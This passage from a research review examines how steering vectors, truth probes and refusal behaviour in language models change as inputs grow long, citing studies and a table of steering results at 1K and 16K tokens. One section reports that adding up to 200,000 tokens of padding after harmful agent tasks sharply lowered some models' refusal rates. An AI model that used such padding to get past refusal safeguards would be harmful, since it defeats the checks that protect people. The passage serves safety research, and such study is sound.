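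The direction probably didn't rotate either, because it still separated true from false answers to general questions. Instead, the activations for particular claims moved from one side to the other. Estimating the direction again on general facts would give much the same vector and wouldn't fix the problem. Even if the contract team's probe still ranks statements about cities correctly at 60,000 tokens, it might not do so for statements about the contract. The padding test should therefore include statements about the document as well as unrelated ones.

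The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction just before the answer, and steering along it normally pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely for questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it worked as intended. Two conversations are too few to tell how common such reversals are.

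### Steering as the context grows

Most steering experiments use inputs far shorter than current models can handle. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used "extended contexts" of only about 1,000 tokens. They compared vectors added at every token with vectors added at just four tokens of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the four-token vectors scored 0.39 out of 2 on these prompts and the every-token vectors scored 0.70, although the four-token vectors had done slightly better on short instructions. In Qwen2.5 32B, the four-token vectors stayed ahead, at 1.08 compared with 0.90. Where a vector is added may therefore matter more as inputs grow, at least in small models.

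Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact from texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Their main method adds a vector r to each head's query, which changes the attention score for token j by an amount proportional to r · kⱼ, where kⱼ is that token's key. This method works only by changing where heads attend, so it can draw attention away from the few tokens a task depends on. To limit this, they removed the part of r that causes such shifts in the most affected heads.

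| Method | Used quotation marks, 1K | Used quotation marks, 16K | Found the fact, 1K | Found the fact, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | | 100% | 97.8% |
| Vector added to queries | 88.5% | 36.4% | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Vector added to the input of attention | 89.6% | 65.8% | 98.3% | 55.7% |
| Corrected query vector | 84.6% | 71.6% | 99.8% | 88.2% |

The steep decline for query vectors may not apply to steering vectors in the residual stream, because the long-text test did not include them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that refusal steering works mainly by changing what attention heads write rather than where they attend. Freezing all attention scores during steering reduced its performance by only 8.83%. The input-of-attention method also changes what heads write, and it lost much less of its effect than the query vectors did.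 But it damaged retrieval the most, so a team should check that a steered model can still use the document.

Steering can act on every new token in a conversation, which gives it at least one advantage over an instruction. *DIAL* (2026) combined ten requests into one conversation and specified a concept only once. The paper's steering method preserved the concept in later turns better than an instruction in the first message did, and training on long contexts reduced the remaining drift.

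### Why refusal rates cannot settle the question

Behavioural studies cover much longer inputs. Hadeliya and colleagues gave AI agents harmful multi-step tasks, with as many as 200,000 random tokens added after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell slightly before jumping near the model's 128,000-token limit.

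Refusal rates could change with input length, and differently in each model, even if the refusal direction stayed the same. The agents also got worse at harmless tasks, where GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow the request might fail to refuse it, or might give an answer that the judge counts as a refusal. The companies that serve the models may also apply their own filters.

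In a standard transformer with fixed rotary settings, text placed after a request can't change the activations at the request. A harmfulness probe applied at the end of the request, where Cao and colleagues found the signal most stable, would therefore give the same score with or without the 200,000 tokens of padding that follow. Any change in activations that causes the new refusal rates must occur later, in the padding or where the model begins its answer. The refusal signal there could be weaker, point in a new direction, or be unchanged but have less influence on the output. To find out which, researchers would have to read and steer those later activations, which is possible for DeepSeek-V3.1 because its weights are public.

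Safety training shows a similar gap between short and long inputs. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on safety examples with long contexts, and separately on the same questions and answers without the contexts. Both training sets also included general long-text instructions. On a multiple-choice test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the share of safe responses rose from 43.2% to 54.5% with the long examples and to 50.4% with the short ones. The gain from the short examples was about 64% as large as the gain from the long ones, and for Qwen2.5 7B it was 62% as large. A refusal direction estimated from short requests might also carry over only partly to long inputs, but this experiment didn't measure the models' activations.
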